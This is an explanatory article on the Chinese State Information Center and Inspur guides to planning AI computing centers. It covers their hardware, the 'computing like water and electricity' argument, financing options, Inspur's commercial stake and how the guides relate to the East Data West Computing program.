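# The State Information Center and Inspur Guides to Building AI Computing Centers in China

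## The guides, their authors and the policy behind them

The State Information Center (SIC) is a research body under China's central planning ministry, and Inspur (浪潮) is a large Chinese server maker. In late 2020 they published the *Guide to the Planning and Construction of Intelligent Computing Centers* (*智能计算中心规划建设指南*), a 34-page handbook for cities that wanted to build such centers. Intelligent computing centers (智能计算中心, or 智算中心 for short) are data centers equipped with chips made for artificial intelligence. The guide covers what a center is for, what equipment goes into it, who should pay for it and how a city should manage the project. A second guide, on the "innovative development" of the centers, followed in January 2023. Both appeared as Chinese officials were coming to treat computing power (算力), the capacity to process data, as a resource to produce and distribute, much like electricity.

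### What the centers contain

The Beijing municipal government's *名词解释*, a glossary of data-center terms, defines an intelligent computing center by its hardware, as clusters of servers, built on GPUs, FPGAs and similar chips, that supply computing for developing, training and running AI models. The SIC and Inspur add a social element by defining the center as public infrastructure that supplies computing, data and algorithm services.

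An AI computing center differs from an ordinary data center in its chips. An ordinary server relies on a central processing unit (CPU), which is good at varied work such as following branching instructions, responding to users and coordinating many tasks. Running an AI model mostly involves repeating the same simple arithmetic. In each layer of a neural network, the computer multiplies the incoming numbers by a grid of numbers called weights and adds up the products. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs needs a million multiplications and nearly as many additions. Because no output depends on another, a graphics processing unit (GPU), which has thousands of small arithmetic units, can calculate many of them at once. Engineers can also use an FPGA, whose circuits they can reconfigure after manufacture, or an ASIC, which they design for one kind of task. In the 2020 guide, the SIC and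 Inspur say these accelerators are 10 to 100 times as fast as a general-purpose processor.

In the design that the SIC and Inspur describe, each server pairs CPUs with several accelerators, and a fast network joins the servers into a cluster. The network matters because a large model can be too big for a single chip. In one common way of dividing the training, each chip processes its own portion of the data and calculates how the weights should change. The chips must then add their results together before any of them can take the next step, so a slow network would leave expensive processors idle. The SIC and Inspur recommend linking the chips in a ring, where each chip passes partial sums to its neighbor until all of them have the total.

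Scheduling software on top of the hardware pools the chips, divides them into standard units, assigns those units to users' jobs and takes them back when the jobs end. A customer can ask for an amount of computing without knowing which machine will run the job. This is the technical basis for the guide's repeated comparison of computing to water and electricity.

The SIC and Inspur distinguish intelligent computing centers from supercomputing centers, where scientists run simulations of weather or industrial processes, and from cloud data centers, where companies and public bodies rent capacity for all sorts of software. The second distinction is less sharp than their comparison suggests, because elsewhere in the guide they advise cities with large data centers to convert them by adding GPUs and a platform of shared AI models.

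### How to read PFLOPS and EFLOPS

Planners rate the centers in FLOPS, the number of floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point) they can perform each second. One PFLOPS is a thousand trillion (10<sup>15</sup>) operations per second, and one EFLOPS is 1,000 times that (10<sup>18</sup>). According to the Beijing government's glossary, one EFLOPS equals the output of about 500,000 mainstream server CPUs or two million mainstream laptops.

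These ratings mean little without the precision, the number of binary digits the computer uses to store each value. Scientific simulation usually calls for 64 digits (double precision), while neural networks tolerate rougher arithmetic and often run at 16 (half precision, or FP16). The same chip performs many more operations per second at 16 digits than at 64, so a half-precision rating makes a machine look far more powerful than a double-precision one would. Shanghai's Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization specified the precision when it set a target of more than 1,000 PFLOPS "(FP16)" for the city's public computing platform by the end of 2023. *Intelligent computing a new engine driving China's digital economy* (Gu, 2023), a People's Daily article, lists a new center in Ningbo at 100 PFLOPS in half precision and one in Tianjin at 120 PFLOPS with no precision given, so readers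 can't tell from these figures which center is more powerful.

Size also limits what a center can do. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), a study of how AI computing facilities serve their users, states that training a large foundation model requires computing power at the EFLOPS scale, with a cluster of ten thousand high-end accelerators. Centers on the scale of 100 PFLOPS can run finished models, or train and adjust small ones with roughly ten billion parameters (adjustable numbers) or fewer. By that measure, the Ningbo center at its opening was suited to using and adapting AI models but was far too small to create the largest ones.

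### The State Information Center and Inspur

The SIC's parent is the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), a ministry-level agency. The NDRC draws up national economic plans, devises macroeconomic policy and sets the prices of certain commodities, according to the translators' summary in its *National Development and Reform Commission Budget (2017)*. The SIC has no comparable authority. Devex's *State Information Center of China*, a profile in a directory of development organizations, describes it as a public institution directly affiliated to the NDRC that serves as a think tank and advisory body. The government founded it in January 1987 as part of a national system for economic information, and in 2010 also assigned it to administer China's e-government network. Its staff forecast the economy, study policy and advise officials at every level on digital projects, and the guides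 are part of this advice.

The SIC's Department of Informatization and Industry Development is responsible for the guides. Shan Zhiguang (单志广) headed the department when the 2020 guide came out. He also ran the SIC's research center on smart cities, which use networked data to manage traffic, emergencies and public services. Shan became the public voice of the project. At the launch he said that "in the intelligent age, computing power is the core productive force," presenting AI computing as an input to the whole economy. He still led the department in February 2023, when Gu quoted him in People's Daily.

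The guide's preface names only "Inspur" (浪潮), which is a group of companies, and does not specify which of them took part. The two most relevant here are Inspur Information, a server maker listed in Shenzhen under the code 000977, and Inspur Cloud, which sells computing as a service. Pu (2023), an analyst writing for a Chinese brokerage, ranked Inspur Information first in AI servers both in China and worldwide, but the ranking deserves some caution because brokers publish such notes to interest investors in shares. Cyberport (2024), a technology park in Hong Kong, announced in November 2024 that Inspur Cloud would open there and help build computing clusters for the city.

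Inspur sells the AI servers that it and the SIC advise cities to buy. In the guide, they describe these servers as the "core and foundation" of producing computing power. They recommend no brand, and their account of the hardware is conventional for its date. Inspur's commercial interest matters more for questions of judgment, such as how many cities need a center at all and what kind of firm should build one. The SIC and Inspur favor builders that are industry leaders controlled by state capital. Inspur has a strong claim to be an industry leader. Whether it is also controlled by state capital depends on who controls its parent group, in which the Shandong provincial government is generally understood to hold a large stake.

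The SIC has also worked in this way with another supplier, the telecommunications and chip company Huawei. The two jointly led the drafting of a research report on high-speed links for regional computing networks, which the SIC released at a big-data fair in Guiyang in August 2025.

### From a policy category to a guide

On 20 April 2020 the NDRC defined the scope of "new infrastructure" (新型基础设施) for the first time. Chinese leaders had been promoting the term as a digital counterpart to roads and railways. According to the SIC and Inspur's preface, the NDRC named intelligent computing centers as a leading example of computing infrastructure, which it classed as a type of information infrastructure. The definition gave these centers a place in national investment policy when few cities had such a facility.

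In the same preface, the SIC and Inspur write that Inspur "with foresight" put forward the concept of the intelligent computing center in April 2020. They don't give the day, so it is unclear whether Inspur's proposal came before or after the NDRC's definition, and how far one influenced the other. Inspur also co-wrote the preface, which is a reason not to rely on its claim of foresight. The preface does establish that the company and the planners took up the same idea within weeks of each other, and that the SIC and Inspur then began joint research on it.

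They could also cite the State Council's national plan for AI, which had already called for high-performance computing infrastructure, and the government's economic plan for 2020, which promised about ten regional clusters of data centers and intelligent computing centers. That promise was an early form of the thinking behind East Data West Computing, the program launched in 2022 to concentrate data centers in national hubs. By October 2020 the government had also approved 13 pilot zones for AI innovation, including Beijing, Shanghai and Hefei. The SIC said that local governments were already making plans and that the research was meant to help them build in a healthy and orderly way.

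Shan's department and Inspur unveiled the guide on 17 November 2020, at the Shanghai session of a smart-city congress that ran at the same time in Barcelona and New York. Huanqiu's *《智能计算中心规划建设指南》正式发布* (2020) presented it as the first authoritative and thorough treatment of its subject. The complete text came out on 10 December, according to Huanqiu's *《智能计算中心规划建设指南》全文发布* (2020), which is why some references date the guide to November and others to December. The State Information Center (2020) also condensed it into a short set of slides, dated December on the cover.

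The SIC issued the second guide, the *Guide to the Innovative Development of Intelligent Computing Centers* (智能计算中心创新发展指南), in January 2023, but it is much less well documented than the first. Neither the full text nor a page on which the SIC or Inspur lists the authors appears to be openly available online, so Inspur's formal role and the exact day of publication are unconfirmed. The nearest thing to an official companion piece is Gu's article in the party newspaper on 10 February 2023. Gu describes the centers as built on the latest AI theories and an advanced AI computing architecture, and as supplying computing, data and algorithm services. This closely follows the SIC's 2020 definition, though Gu mentions neither guide and does not name Inspur.

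### Advice, not regulation

Only the SIC's department appears on the title page of the 2020 guide, but the copyright notice assigns the text, tables and images jointly to the SIC and Inspur. The guide has a version number, 2020.12, where a Chinese government order would have an official document number. The SIC and Inspur say the guide is meant as "reference" for local governments. They often write that a city "should" do something, but their recommendations are not binding. For binding requirements, they refer readers to the existing reviews of energy use, site, land and environmental impact, which a project still has to pass.

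Shanghai's Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization (2025) issued the city's own building guidelines as a numbered notice in January 2025. It told anyone applying to build an intelligent computing center to follow them, and required strict compliance with the city's controls throughout a project's life. At the national level, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and other central bodies drew up the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, a government industrial policy that set national targets for 2023, 2024 and 2025. The SIC, by contrast, can neither approve a project nor set a national target. Its influence is indirect and hard to measure. A mayor's office may well listen to a research body that answers to the country's chief planning agency, especially when the advice matches a category that the agency has just created.

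Separately from the guides, Inspur produces annual assessments of China's AI computing power with International Data Corporation (IDC), an American market research firm. The series is older than the guides, as IDC and Inspur's *2018-2019年中国人工智能计算力发展评估报告* shows, and it continues. Zhao (2026), in *《2026年中国人工智能计算力发展评估报告》发布*, reported the release of the latest edition in Beijing on 21 September 2026. China Daily's *Nation's AI rise seen boosting intelligent computing power* (2026) likewise attributes that edition to IDC and Inspur Information alone. In the assessments, the two companies estimate and forecast the market, including the country's total AI computing capacity in EFLOPS, but do not explain how a city should finance or run a center. Readers can easily confuse the assessments with the guides, because the SIC and Inspur cite IDC's market forecasts in the 2020 guide, and Gu put an IDC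 estimate of national capacity a few lines above Shan's remarks.

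## The case for AI computing as a public utility

The SIC and Inspur want AI computing to become a basic public service "like water and electricity" (像水电一样). They think a city should build one center that everybody can use. A small manufacturer or the city's traffic department then wouldn't have to build a data center to use AI, just as a household doesn't have to build a power station to run a washing machine.

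The guides' argument starts with cost. The guides cite an OpenAI estimate that the computing behind deep learning models had grown 300,000-fold since 2012. Hardware on that scale is expensive, and a firm that trains a model once or twice a year would leave it idle the rest of the time. Suppose ten firms each need 100 chips for one month a year. They would need 1,000 chips in total if each bought its own, but they could share 100 if their busy months never overlapped.

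Sharing saves less money the more users' busy months coincide, and a firm that keeps its chips running all year gains little from it. Gu gives the example of Haomo.AI, a self-driving startup that lowered its training costs by setting up its own 670-PFLOPS center in January 2023. The case for sharing is therefore strongest for small and occasional users, who are also the users the SIC and Inspur mainly have in mind: small and medium-sized firms, startups and traditional manufacturers.

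The guides extend the argument to data and algorithms, which takes the centers well beyond the role of a power company. City departments keep separate records, so a team modeling traffic or floods may have only a fraction of the city's data. A shared center could combine the records and give every team more and better training data. It would also offer open-source algorithms free or at low cost, and large companies could open their own algorithms and data to firms with weak IT departments.

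In *智能计算中心发展态势研究*, an article on the centers' development published by the telecom equipment maker ZTE, Jiao Yishuo and Di Shaoyan (2023) also expected the centers to make AI computing much easier for ordinary firms to use. This is a reason to share computers, but not necessarily for the public to own them. The SIC and Inspur never compare the cost of a public center with that of renting from a commercial cloud. Their economic figures are forecasts for AI as a whole, such as McKinsey's estimate that it would add 0.8 to 1.4 percentage points a year to China's growth, and commercial computing could deliver that growth too. In August 2022 the private company Alibaba Cloud launched an AI platform to support two very large centers (12 and 3 EFLOPS, according to Gu), and a Peking University team used the platform for drug research.

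### The definition and the comparison table

The full 2020 definition adds technical detail to the idea of public infrastructure for computing, data and algorithm services. An intelligent computing center uses the latest AI theory and a leading computing architecture, and it produces, aggregates, schedules and releases computing power. The definition also includes the results the SIC and Inspur hope for: open data, clusters of innovative firms, a larger AI industry, wider use of AI in other industries and smarter government. This makes it awkward to apply, because a building full of GPUs that attracted no firms would meet only the technical part.

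They set the new centers beside two older kinds of facility in a table, which reads in condensed form:

| | Supercomputing center | Cloud data center | Intelligent computing center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Support for researchers and scientific computing | Lower costs or higher profits for users | A larger AI industry, AI in other industries, smarter government |
| Technical standards | Varied parallel designs that are hard to connect | Varied standards, duplicate building and uneven security; links within one provider but not between providers | Common standards, unified planning, interconnection and high security |
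| Function | Large scientific and engineering calculations | Low-cost hosting of software for companies and governments | Supply of computing, data sharing, support for an AI ecosystem and for industrial clusters |
| Typical uses | Basic science, manufacturing, medicine, simulation, weather | A wide and growing range of applications | Language processing, smart manufacturing, self-driving, farming, flood control |
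| Ownership and operation | Government research bodies invest, build and operate | Industry giants or governments invest and build; companies operate; users pay for what they use | Government invests and directs; companies build and operate |

The comparison is uneven because the SIC and Inspur list faults that had shown up in practice for the two older types, such as duplicate building and poor connections, but describe what planners intended for the new type, which few cities had in 2020.

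Interconnection in particular was years away. The *算力互联互通行动计划*, a later government action plan for interconnecting computing power, set a target of 2026 for a fairly complete system of standards, identifiers and rules, and 2028 for linking most of the country's public computing through standard connections.

The missing standards matter to the utility argument because computing, unlike electricity, isn't interchangeable. A washing machine works the same whichever power station supplies it, but software tuned for one company's AI chip may run badly on another's, or not at all. *智能算力服务研究报告*, a study of AI computing services by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2026), describes something close to the 2020 vision, with users reaching many kinds of chips over the internet through a single interface and receiving measured amounts of computing on demand. It also reports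 that incompatible and scattered hardware, slow networks and a mismatch between supply and demand increasingly hold the industry back.

### How a center would handle one job

The SIC and Inspur divide a center's work into four operations, and their vocabulary also draws on the comparison with electricity. They call the AI servers 算力机组, borrowing the word for a generating set in a power station.

Factory inspection is one of the uses the guides discuss at length. Human inspectors are slow, and factories struggle to recruit them for such dull work. Older machine-vision systems can't reliably recognize irregular defects. According to the SIC and Inspur, machine vision covered less than 5% of the global quality-inspection market. Suppose a maker of metal parts has several hundred thousand photographs of its products, and its inspectors have labeled each one "sound" or "faulty." The firm wants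 a model that can sort new parts as they come off the line.

**Producing computing power.** The center's AI servers do the arithmetic. During training, the model processes a batch of photographs and predicts which parts are faulty. The software compares the predictions with the inspectors' labels, calculates how each weight contributed to the errors and adjusts the weights slightly. It repeats this over the whole collection many times. Once the model is accurate enough, the factory can use it on new photographs, a stage called inference. Each inference takes far less computation than training, but a busy production line may need thousands of quick inferences an hour.

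The SIC and Inspur recommend separate servers for training and inference. They prefer GPUs for training because GPU software is mature, and they note that FPGAs respond quickly and use little power during inference. ASICs can be more efficient than either, and their unit cost falls as the manufacturer ships more of them. The SIC and Inspur suggest that cities compare servers using two international performance tests, MLPerf and SPEC ML.

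The center aggregates computing power by joining many servers with a fast network and shared storage, since one server may not finish a job in reasonable time. In 2020 data centers were moving from 10-gigabit to 25-gigabit connections, and engineers were experimenting with 100-gigabit and 400-gigabit ones. The guide also calls for network hardware that takes over some data handling from the servers' processors, leaving them free for the main calculation.

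Storage can slow down a job like this one just as easily. Each of the several hundred thousand photographs is a small file, and a disk loses time on every separate read or write. The SIC and Inspur recommend storage software that packs small files into larger ones, which cuts the number of disk operations. The software also moves files between fast and slow storage according to their size, type and age, so last year's photographs don't fill the most expensive disks.

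At the scheduling stage, the factory has to share the pool of chips with other users. Containers, which are sealed packages of a program and the software it depends on, keep the factory's job separate from theirs.

The SIC and Inspur describe three policies for dividing up the pool. A quota limits how much each user can take. Under oversubscription, the center promises its users more computing in total than it has, expecting that they won't all claim their share at once. If they do, some will have to wait. Load balancing matters most after training, when it spreads the factory's inspection requests over several servers so that none falls behind. The saving from shared chips depends heavily on scheduling, because a public center that schedules poorly can leave its hardware idle just as a private owner would.

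The last operation, releasing the computing power, turns it into a product that a factory without AI engineers can use. The center supplies suitable algorithms, in this case probably a convolutional neural network, which detects local patterns such as edges and scratches and combines them into larger shapes. It also supplies tools for preparing the images, training the model and then compressing it. Automated software can try out different network designs and settings, which reduces the need for specialists. The factory can then take away a model file to run beside the production line, where it keeps working if the internet connection fails. It can also connect its own software to the model through a programming interface, or send photographs to an online service, which saves it from buying and maintaining an inference server.

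However, cheap computing removes only some of the obstacles. The inspectors still had to label the photographs. In their discussion of medical imaging, the SIC and Inspur write that labeled data influences the result of training more than the algorithm does, and that good labels from doctors are severely scarce. A firm with few examples of a rare defect has a similar problem, and more chips won't solve it. Sharing data might solve it if rival manufacturers agreed to pool pictures of their faulty goods, but the guide doesn't explain why they would.

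### Who should pay, build and operate

The SIC and Inspur recommend that government be the main investor in AI computing centers. They class the centers with gas, water and power systems, which governments usually pay for. They also cite security, because a center connects computing, data and applications from all over a city, and they fear that private or foreign capital could monopolize it.

The SIC and Inspur say a company should build the center, because companies are better at developing technology and new industries. They would restrict the choice to a leading firm in the industry, controlled by state capital. In principle, a wider range of organizations could operate the center, but for now the SIC and Inspur prefer that the builder also run it under contract, because the work demands so much money and expertise. With the investor's consent, the builder may pass operations to a specialist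 company that is also controlled by the government or state capital.

Within this framework a city could choose among three ways of funding a center:

- **Government alone.** The city pays from its budget and owns the finished center. It keeps full control and can set an example for others, but its officials need to be good at managing schedules, costs and risks.
- **A jointly owned project company.** The city and a business put up capital in agreed shares, with the city holding control. The new company designs, finances, builds and runs the center, and charges government and business customers for its services. This brings in outside money and professional managers, and moves some of the risk off the public books.
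- **National, local and company cooperation.** A city and its business partners apply together for a national pilot project. The central and local governments supply the capital in proportion, the local government takes charge of construction, and the company contributes mainly by running the technology and nurturing AI startups.

The SIC and Inspur are franker about the drawbacks in the slide version of the guide, which compares four general ways of delivering digital infrastructure. They warn that direct government investment puts the whole burden on the budget and may use the money inefficiently. When companies build and operate on their own account, governments spend less but have weaker control and risk being held hostage by a big company (大企业绑架风险). Governments can also buy services, which the SIC and Inspur consider flexible and efficient but less suited to stable long-term cooperation.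 They name cloud computing as something to buy this way.

That last example counts against their main recommendation. If a city can buy ordinary cloud computing as a service, it could presumably buy AI computing too, without owning a center. The SIC and Inspur would answer that AI centers are more strategic and that the market can't yet supply enough computing. The second point was plausible in 2020, but it weakens as commercial capacity grows. Public ownership also doesn't remove the hostage problem, because a city that relies on one firm to build and run its center may find that only that firm understands the system well enough to repair or expand it.

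National officials have since given the market a larger role. The 2023 action plan for computing infrastructure calls for following demand, diversifying supply, and attracting "all kinds" of market participants. The interconnection plan calls for the market to lead and government to promote. Both plans cover ordinary and scientific computing as well as AI, so they aren't a rejection of the 2020 advice. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology came closer to rejecting it in November 2025, when its researchers said that centers led by local governments or state investors in particular needed to deliver more value.

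### Inspur's interest in the advice

A skeptical reader could object that Inspur, a state-backed server maker, helped write a specification that suits companies like itself. This objection is an inference from the guide's text and Inspur's business, and no published critic is known to have made it.

The recommendations closely fit Inspur's business. On a product page for its AI computing platform, Inspur offers government and business customers servers, high-performance storage, fast networks and software that pools different kinds of chips. These are the main components needed for the first three operations. The preference for a state-controlled industry leader leaves Inspur with fewer possible competitors. Combining construction with operation would also give the winning firm a continuing contract and a strong position when the servers need replacing.

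The SIC and Inspur warn of private and foreign monopolies, a fear that is common in Chinese infrastructure policy and doesn't need a commercial motive to explain it. They also tell cities to support many types of chip, follow common standards and keep their systems open, which should make it easier to change suppliers. A center that accepts chips from several makers depends less on any one chipmaker, but it still needs a company like Inspur to build the servers that hold them.

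Later events suggest that the guide didn't secure the market for Inspur. Huawei had taken part in building 19 intelligent computing centers by May 2023, according to the brokerage analysts Liu Wenshu and Li Peijing (2023) in *算力中心铸就大模型时代基座*. Huawei's employees formally own the company, so on paper it wouldn't have met the guide's condition of state control. Cities evidently ignored that advice or interpreted it loosely.

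Other firms also led the work on formal engineering rules. In April 2025, the China Association for Engineering Construction Standardization issued the *智能计算中心设计标准* (2025), a design standard for the centers that took effect that September. A China Mobile design institute and the server maker Sugon, one of Inspur's rivals, led the drafting. Inspur was one of six contributing organizations, as was the Chinese arm of the French company Schneider Electric. Inspur may still have had a commercial motive in 2020, but the stronger objection, that it wrote the rules for its own market, is hard to defend.

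### What the 2023 guide added

The second guide reportedly has four themes: computing as infrastructure, algorithms as infrastructure, services packaged for users, and greener facilities, but the full text was not available to confirm them. Gu's article doesn't mention the guide but is consistent with the first three themes. It also quotes Shan's prediction that the centers would become "major production and supply centers of computing power."

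If the reports are right, most of the second guide develops ideas from the first. In 2020 the SIC and Inspur had already called the centers public computing infrastructure and proposed a common platform of algorithms and models. Their model files, programming interfaces and online services were by then packaged for users. The second guide would differ mainly in putting more emphasis on finished AI services and less on the machines.

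Making the facilities greener would be a bigger change from the original guidance. In 2020 the State Information Center and Inspur mentioned saving energy, asked for well-cooled servers and reminded cities to complete the usual energy reviews, but they set no efficiency target. The national action plan of October 2023 gave considerable weight to energy efficiency and carbon emissions.

In May 2023, Inspur Information and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology also produced a book on green computing, or 绿色算力 (Inspur Information 2023). In its foreword, the computer scientist Zheng Weimin writes that the number of data-center racks had been growing by about 30% a year, and that computing equipment accounts for more than half of a data center's energy use. He recommends wider use of liquid cooling, which removes heat more effectively than air, and servers that do more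 work per unit of electricity, advice that would give cities another reason to buy new servers.

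## City centers or national hubs: the link to East Data West Computing

Electricity is also one of the main reasons for East Data West Computing (东数西算), the national program to concentrate data centers in designated hubs and send suitable work from the east of the country to the west. The SIC and Inspur encourage cities to build their own AI centers, but the program's officials want most large centers built where land and power are cheap, or at least in a few planned clusters. A city could therefore get conflicting advice about the same project.

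### The program and its hubs

China launched the program in February 2022 with plans for eight computing hubs and ten data center clusters, according to Global Times' *China aims to establish a comprehensive computing power infrastructure system by 2025* (2023). The program would send data from the east to the electricity supply in the west. China Telecom's cloud division, in *东数西算加快云网与数据融合* (2022), called it the country's fourth "super project," after those that carry water from south to north, and gas and electricity from west to east.

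Four of the hubs are regions with many users: Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai, Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao on the southern coast, and Chengdu-Chongqing inland. The other four are Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia, which have plenty of renewable energy and a suitable climate. Some hubs are therefore in the east, and a rule that favors hubs also favors much of the rich coast.

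China Electronics News (2022) explained the reasoning two months after the launch. Data and demand were growing fastest in the east, where land and power were short. The west had plenty of both, and its cooler air reduced the electricity needed for cooling. But cheap power alone hadn't brought in enough customers. Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had been building large data centers for six or seven years, and less than half the racks in western centers were in use.

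### Which work can move

Distance matters because light takes a millisecond to travel about 200 kilometers through optical fiber, and switching equipment and indirect routes add to the delay. The 2021 plan for the hubs, *全国一体化大数据中心协同创新体系算力枢纽实施方案*, set a general limit of 20 milliseconds, one way, for data center clusters. The limit was 10 milliseconds for centers inside cities, which would handle the most urgent work, such as high-frequency trading, connected vehicles and smart factories.

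If 1,500 kilometers of fiber connect a coastal city to a western cluster, light takes 7.5 milliseconds to make the trip. In its 2023 action plan, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) aimed to keep delays between hub clusters within 1.5 times the theoretical minimum, which would be about 11 milliseconds here. That delay is within the limit for clusters but slightly exceeds the limit for urgent city work.

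The parts factory that wants to train an inspection model could easily use the western cluster. If it has 300,000 photographs of two megabytes each, it can send them all over a one-gigabit line in about 80 minutes. The training then runs inside the distant center, so the delay on the line hardly matters. Checking parts as they pass a camera is more urgent, but the factory could do that with a model file on its own premises, as the SIC and Inspur suggest. It might not need a city center for either step.

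Wu Hequan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, suggested a similar division of work in 2022. According to China Electronics News, he advised the west to concentrate on "cold" data, which users access less often and which he said made up 80% of the total. His examples included model training, data cleaning, rendering and backups. He thought the east should keep video calls, financial trading, remote medicine and inference.

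Chatbots have since weakened the case for keeping inference in the east. A chatbot may take several seconds to write an answer, so its user is unlikely to notice another 20 milliseconds. Lian (2026) describes a plan by Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, to sell answers for "token service fees" as well as rent out machines. Tokens are the small units of text that language models process. A trading section for tokens opened in Hohhot in May 2026, though Lian notes that its volume and activity are still unproven.

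### The guides' advice to cities

The SIC and Inspur published the 2020 guide 14 months before East Data West Computing launched, and they never mention the program in it. They do cite an NDRC project to build the ten or so regional clusters promised in the economic plan for 2020, as part of a "national integrated big data center" system. Officials used the same phrase in the title of their 2021 hub plan, and in 2022 they launched ten clusters. The program thus grew out of the NDRC project, and there is no sign that it grew out of the guide.

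The 2023 guide appeared a year after the program was launched and may discuss it directly, but checking this would require the full text. In Gu's article that February, Shan discusses only the centers. Gu doesn't mention the program either, though he reports that more than 30 cities were building or planning centers, most of them in the east.

In 2020 the SIC and Inspur thought two kinds of city would need a center most: medium-sized or larger cities with enough people and economic strength to serve smaller cities around them, and cities that had made AI a priority and already had the talent, money and technology to build on. They also told cities to settle the uses, the market area and the source of returns before building, to avoid "blind" investment. But they set no minimum population, so a great many Chinese cities could place themselves in the first group. They also gave no maximum size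 for a center and no way to decide whether a neighbor's center was close enough to share.

The best argument for a city center is that it can attract and help local firms in ways that a distant one can't. Its staff can learn what a local industry needs and adapt models for companies that have no AI engineers. Taizhou, a manufacturing city in Zhejiang, is a recent example. According to an article published alongside Lian's, its 400-PFLOPS center has adapted models for 60 private companies, and nearly 40 computing firms have gathered in the city. Local mold makers have used AI computing to cut their design time from three days to half a day.

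That article is promotional and doesn't show how much of this the center caused. Taizhou also offered subsidies and recruited companies directly, and those measures might have worked with rented computing. Designing a mold isn't urgent enough to need a machine nearby. Firms that moved to Taizhou for its computing may have left other Chinese cities, so the country as a whole may not have gained.

The guides' comparison with electricity supports the case for hubs, since a city with a good connection to the grid doesn't need its own power station. Sharing should also save more across the whole country than within one city, because users in different places and industries are less likely to be busy at the same time. Thirty small centers can't easily replace one large one for training a large model, because the chips must exchange results at every step and work best close together.

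Dong Zhu, Dong Siying and Ma Pengfei (2026), in *“东数西算”工程如何赋能数据要素*, offer some statistical support. They treated the program as a natural experiment and studied companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen from 2014 to 2023. They found that the program significantly increased firms' use of data, promoted regional growth and reduced regional imbalance. However, they measured data use by analyzing the language of annual reports, and a company may write more about data without using it much more. Their data also end less than two years after the launch. The effect was stronger for large companies, whereas the SIC and Inspur were mainly trying to help small ones.

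The two approaches can work together if cities keep their centers modest and send the heaviest training elsewhere. The 2021 hub plan called for regions outside the hubs to build centers "of moderate scale" (规模适度) for local needs and connect them to the nearest hub. The central government's Digital China plan of February 2023, as quoted in *智能计算产业专利导航摘要* (2024), a patent survey from Zhejiang, likewise called for a sensible arrangement of AI centers and other data centers in tiers. Shanghai's economy and informatization commission promised to take part in East Data West Computing and to build a city platform to distribute work among at least four computing facilities. It wanted the platform to send work across regions by 2025.

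### How far apart they are in size

Gu's figures from early 2023 show that a typical city center could add little to the national supply. Alibaba's planned 12-EFLOPS center in Hebei would have as much computing power as 120 centers like Ningbo's. At the same efficiency, a job that took one day in Hebei would take about four months in Ningbo. Thirty centers of Ningbo's size would together only have matched Alibaba's smaller center, in Ulanqab.

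| Place | Year reported | Rated capacity (PFLOPS) | Equivalent in Ningbo centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ningbo | 2023 | 100 | 1 |
| Tianjin, first phase | 2023 | 120 | 1.2 |
| Alibaba, Ulanqab | 2023 | 3,000 | 30 |
| Alibaba, Hebei (planned) | 2023 | 12,000 | 120 |
| Meishan, Sichuan | 2026 | 232 | 2.3 |
| Taizhou, Zhejiang | 2026 | 400 | 4 |
| Hohhot, all facilities | 2026 | 125,000 | 1,250 |

These ratios are approximate because only Ningbo's figure specifies a numerical precision (half precision). The Hohhot figure covers all of the city's data centers, and 96% of that capacity is AI computing. Lian reports that the city hopes to pass 400,000 PFLOPS by the end of 2026.

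The table is more useful for comparing large and small centers than for comparing west and east. Hebei, Tianjin and Ningbo all lie within regions that have a national hub, though not every city in those regions belongs to a cluster. Some cities also plan on the scale of a hub. In its *深圳市算力基础设施高质量发展行动计划* (2023), Shenzhen set a target of 25 EFLOPS of AI computing at half precision by 2025, which is 250 times the capacity of Ningbo's center. A city like that can be both a city center and a hub, so choosing between the two makes little sense.

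### How national policy moved

In October 2023 MIIT and five other central bodies called for AI centers to be concentrated in western hubs and in "areas with a solid foundation for AI development." The quoted phrase closely matches one of the two kinds of city in the 2020 guide. The other kind, a fairly large city that would serve its neighbors, was no longer included. Officials also wanted closer scrutiny of new projects in areas where less than half of the racks were in use. The English translation has "availability rate" for 上架率, but the term means the share of racks in use, as the Beijing government's glossary explains.

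The plan's target for 2025 was more than 300 EFLOPS of total computing power, with 35% of it, or about 105 EFLOPS, for AI. That is well below the 268 EFLOPS of AI computing that IDC had estimated for 2022. The ministry and IDC must have counted differently, so comparing their figures is not a good way to check either one.

That December, five authorities, including the NDRC and the National Data Bureau, went further. They wanted the hubs to account for more than 60% of the country's new computing power by the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *China accelerates building of national computing power network* (2023). Global Times reported that new data centers were also to get over 80% of their electricity from green sources. The 60% target still allowed building elsewhere, and it didn't require any project to move west, because Shanghai and Shenzhen are also in hub regions.

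The SIC and Inspur had left cities to judge their own needs, but in July 2024 the Chinese government put more direct pressure on individual cities. In an action plan for greener data centers, it called for making the program's layout a "rigid constraint" and said new large data centers should go first to the hub clusters. If a city's existing centers had been open for at least a year and had less than half their racks in use, it should not, in principle, plan another large one, and would have to justify any exception.

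The 2025 interconnection plan deals more with how users reach computing than with where it is located. It would give every public computing resource a standard code recording its owner, location and type, and regional and industry platforms would match those resources with customers. Officials wanted trials of the regional platforms to focus on the hubs. The national node was running by early 2026, according to the *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案*, a plan for building the regional and industry nodes that would join it. If the system works, a small firm won't need to know whether its city owns a center.

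City networks also got support. *Superfast Computing Planned for Urban AI* (Lin, 2025) reported a plan to let users reach computing anywhere in a city within milliseconds. In late 2025, Huanqiu described the result as a three-tier system of national hubs, regional centers and local facilities. It quoted Cao Zhennan, who helps run a national supercomputing research center, on a national network of more than 30 computing centers. Cao hoped to make computing as connected, cheap and easy to use "as water and electricity." The SIC and Inspur had used the same comparison in 2020, but to argue for a center in the city.

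That network was still "gradually taking shape" in June 2026, according to Xinwen Lianbo's *A Rapidly Expanding Computing Network Set to Create Millions of Jobs* (2026). That month, Chongqing's municipal government set a goal of having 100,000 PFLOPS of AI computing available by 2027, partly by drawing on a base in Xinjiang. Chongqing is part of one of the eight hubs, but the Xinjiang base is outside them. Officials still consider cheap western energy when making these decisions, but they no longer keep strictly to the 2022 map.

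### Inspur's centers in the hubs

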